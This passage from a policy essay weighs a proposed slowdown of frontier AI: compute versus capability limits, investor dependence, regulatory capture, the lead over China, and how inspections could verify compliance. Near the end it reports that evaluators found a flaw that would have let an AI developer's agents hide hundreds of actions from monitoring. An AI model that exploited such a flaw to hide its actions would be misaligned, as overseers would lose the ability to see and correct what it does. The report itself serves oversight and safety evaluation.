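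A slowdown would also be easy to evade without supervision. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none was "significantly" more powerful. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could check such decisions if the company had to accept their judgment.

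A limit on compute would slow progress but not stop it, because algorithms would keep improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that they become about three times as efficient each year. Suppose that training compute also triples each year, and that task length depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, which then grows ninefold a year. If a law stopped the growth of training compute, that product would grow only threefold a year, and the doubling time for task length would rise from four months to eight. If the law let compute grow by half each year, the doubling time would be about 5.8 months.

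These figures could be wrong in either direction. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap that covered their experiments would slow efficiency gains too. But AI that sped up research could make up for part of the missing hardware. Unlike a single delay, a limit on compute would probably lower the rate of progress for as long as it lasted.

Amodei prefers limits based on capability. Under his plan, a regulator would block the training or use of models above certain thresholds until their developers had improved safety to match. That could delay development for weeks or years, depending on how hard the safety problems turn out to be.

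### How dependence could defeat a slowdown

Investors have paid for growth that has not happened yet, developers have promised to buy compute they can afford only if their revenue grows much larger, and officials have already stepped in once to protect AI share prices. All of them could lose heavily from a long slowdown, and they have more to lose with each year of borrowing and building. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes AI companies calling for caution while raising large sums to expand.

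In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) answers a reader of his newsletter, Slow Boring, who asked whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble, damage the economy and so force politicians to keep racing. He replies that this reasoning assumes the rest of the economy would not adjust. If data centre construction stopped, the workers and money it uses would not all sit idle. He is probably right over several years, since electricians and builders can work on other things, but less clearly right about the first months of a crash, when households would feel poorer and lenders would be short of money. Politicians tend to respond to those first months.

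Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced its delay. But Tech Trenches notes that the stock was joining several global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it regardless of what Amodei wrote.

Investors also had little reason to mind a delay of this length. If all of a company's future profits arrive six weeks late and investors want a return of 8 per cent a year, the company loses about 0.9 per cent of its value. If they instead cut their forecast of its long-term growth from 5 to 4 per cent, it loses a quarter of its value. A law that slowed progress for years could easily lead investors to make such a cut. So their calm reaction to Anthropic's delay is weak evidence of how they would respond to the kind of slowdown that would gain the most time.

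### How dependence could make a slowdown affordable

The opposite argument is that customers have plenty to do with the models they already have. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren’t even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". They would keep adopting AI if no new model appeared, and developers would save billions of dollars in training costs while selling existing models. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, expects progress to slow even without an agreement, because it makes economic sense for developers to advance only as fast as the market can absorb.

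Existing models earn much more than they cost to serve, and most companies still need years to connect them to their own data and procedures. New models also don't always suit users better. Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and kept working mostly with the older Claude Opus 5.5. He is a single, unusually demanding user, so his experience may not be typical.

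The average customer is an imperfect guide, however. The same PYMNTS article cites an index by the payments company Ramp, which found that the top 1 per cent of businesses provide the vast majority of model companies' revenue from business customers. If 90 firms out of 100 are content with old models but the other 10 provide most of the revenue and always want the best, a developer that stops improving its models could lose most of its sales to a rival in days.

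The argument is therefore much stronger for a slowdown that covers every leading developer, because heavy users would then have no better model to switch to and the developers could keep serving them at a profit. A company that slows down alone risks losing those customers.

Shareholders would still be worse off in a collective slowdown, because they paid for faster growth. The main economic obstacle to a slowdown in 2026 was therefore the money that people expected to make from future models, since most users could have managed with the models they had. That could change if companies begin to plan around improvements that have not happened yet, for example by dismissing staff whom only a better model could replace.

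### Who benefits from each argument

A leading developer has an interest in saying that a slowdown is affordable, because a slowdown would let it keep its lead while spending less on training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Mikhailov adds that a slowdown would invite rules against the open-weight and Chinese models that undercut the leading companies' prices. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of *regulatory capture*, or shaping rules to protect itself from competitors.

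According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic is secretly writing the law, but a public campaign can still serve a company's interests. However, parts of Amodei's proposal would cost Anthropic money. He wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and he wants states to be free to set stricter rules. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

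The people who call a slowdown ruinous have interests too. Chipmakers and data centre owners need orders, lenders need repayment, and a president may want high share prices before an election. A limit would also hurt developers that have fallen behind, by making it harder for them to catch up. These interests don't settle who is right about the economics, but they help predict who would break a voluntary agreement, since a company in fourth place gives up more by stopping than a company in first.

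### What would make restraint last

A durable limit would have to bind every leading developer. Amodei says only a law can secure wide compliance, and he has asked Congress to impose on his competitors the kind of limit Anthropic has set for itself. A law takes away the advantage a company would gain by ignoring the rules, and it gives honest companies an answer to shareholders who want them to go faster. Selland prefers a body the industry pays for and runs, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body might know more about AI than a government agency does, but its members could agree to weaken its rules whenever they all wanted to speed up.

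An American law would not bind China. WPXI cites Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American developers moved to a six-month doubling time while Chinese ones kept doubling every four months, that lead would disappear in 18 to 36 months. Chinese developers might also slow down, since they learn from American models, but nobody can count on it. Amodei proposes cooperating with China on safety while denying it advanced chips. Chip controls could prolong the American lead, but they may also make China less willing to sign a treaty. This seems to be the part of his plan least likely to hold for many years.

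Each party must also be able to check that the others are complying. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability and an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites. It suggested that tracking compute and electricity use could make the plan workable. The same month, OpenAI also warned that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime" (Cuthbertson, 2023, *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*).

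Inspections have to be frequent because the technology moves so fast. With task length doubling every four months, a developer that broke an agreement just after an inspection could increase its models' task length by about 68 per cent before the next one three months later. With weekly inspections, it could gain only about 4 per cent. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside the companies permanently.

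Early experience suggests that such evaluators can find problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. An inspector who enforces a limit would need the right to return and verify such repairs.

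The parties would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives a probability of one-half to every piece of text that actually comes next has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A regulator would have to run the same secret test on every model, and even then a small improvement in prediction might bring a dangerous new ability.

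Compute is easier to measure, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of power. But a fixed limit on compute becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve. If their efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 27 units of compute to train today will take one unit in three years. Companies could then train the models the limit was meant to prevent while staying far below it. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more organisations, or accept that it only delays these models.

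A limit will last longer if it leaves existing services running. Hospitals, banks and software companies would then have little reason to join investors in opposing it. Households similarly kept their electricity when utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors. Developers would also keep an income, and could use many of their training chips to serve customers. But they could also use those chips to train a forbidden model at night, and inspectors could not detect this from a power meter. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, which developers will be reluctant to share because they also contain trade secrets.
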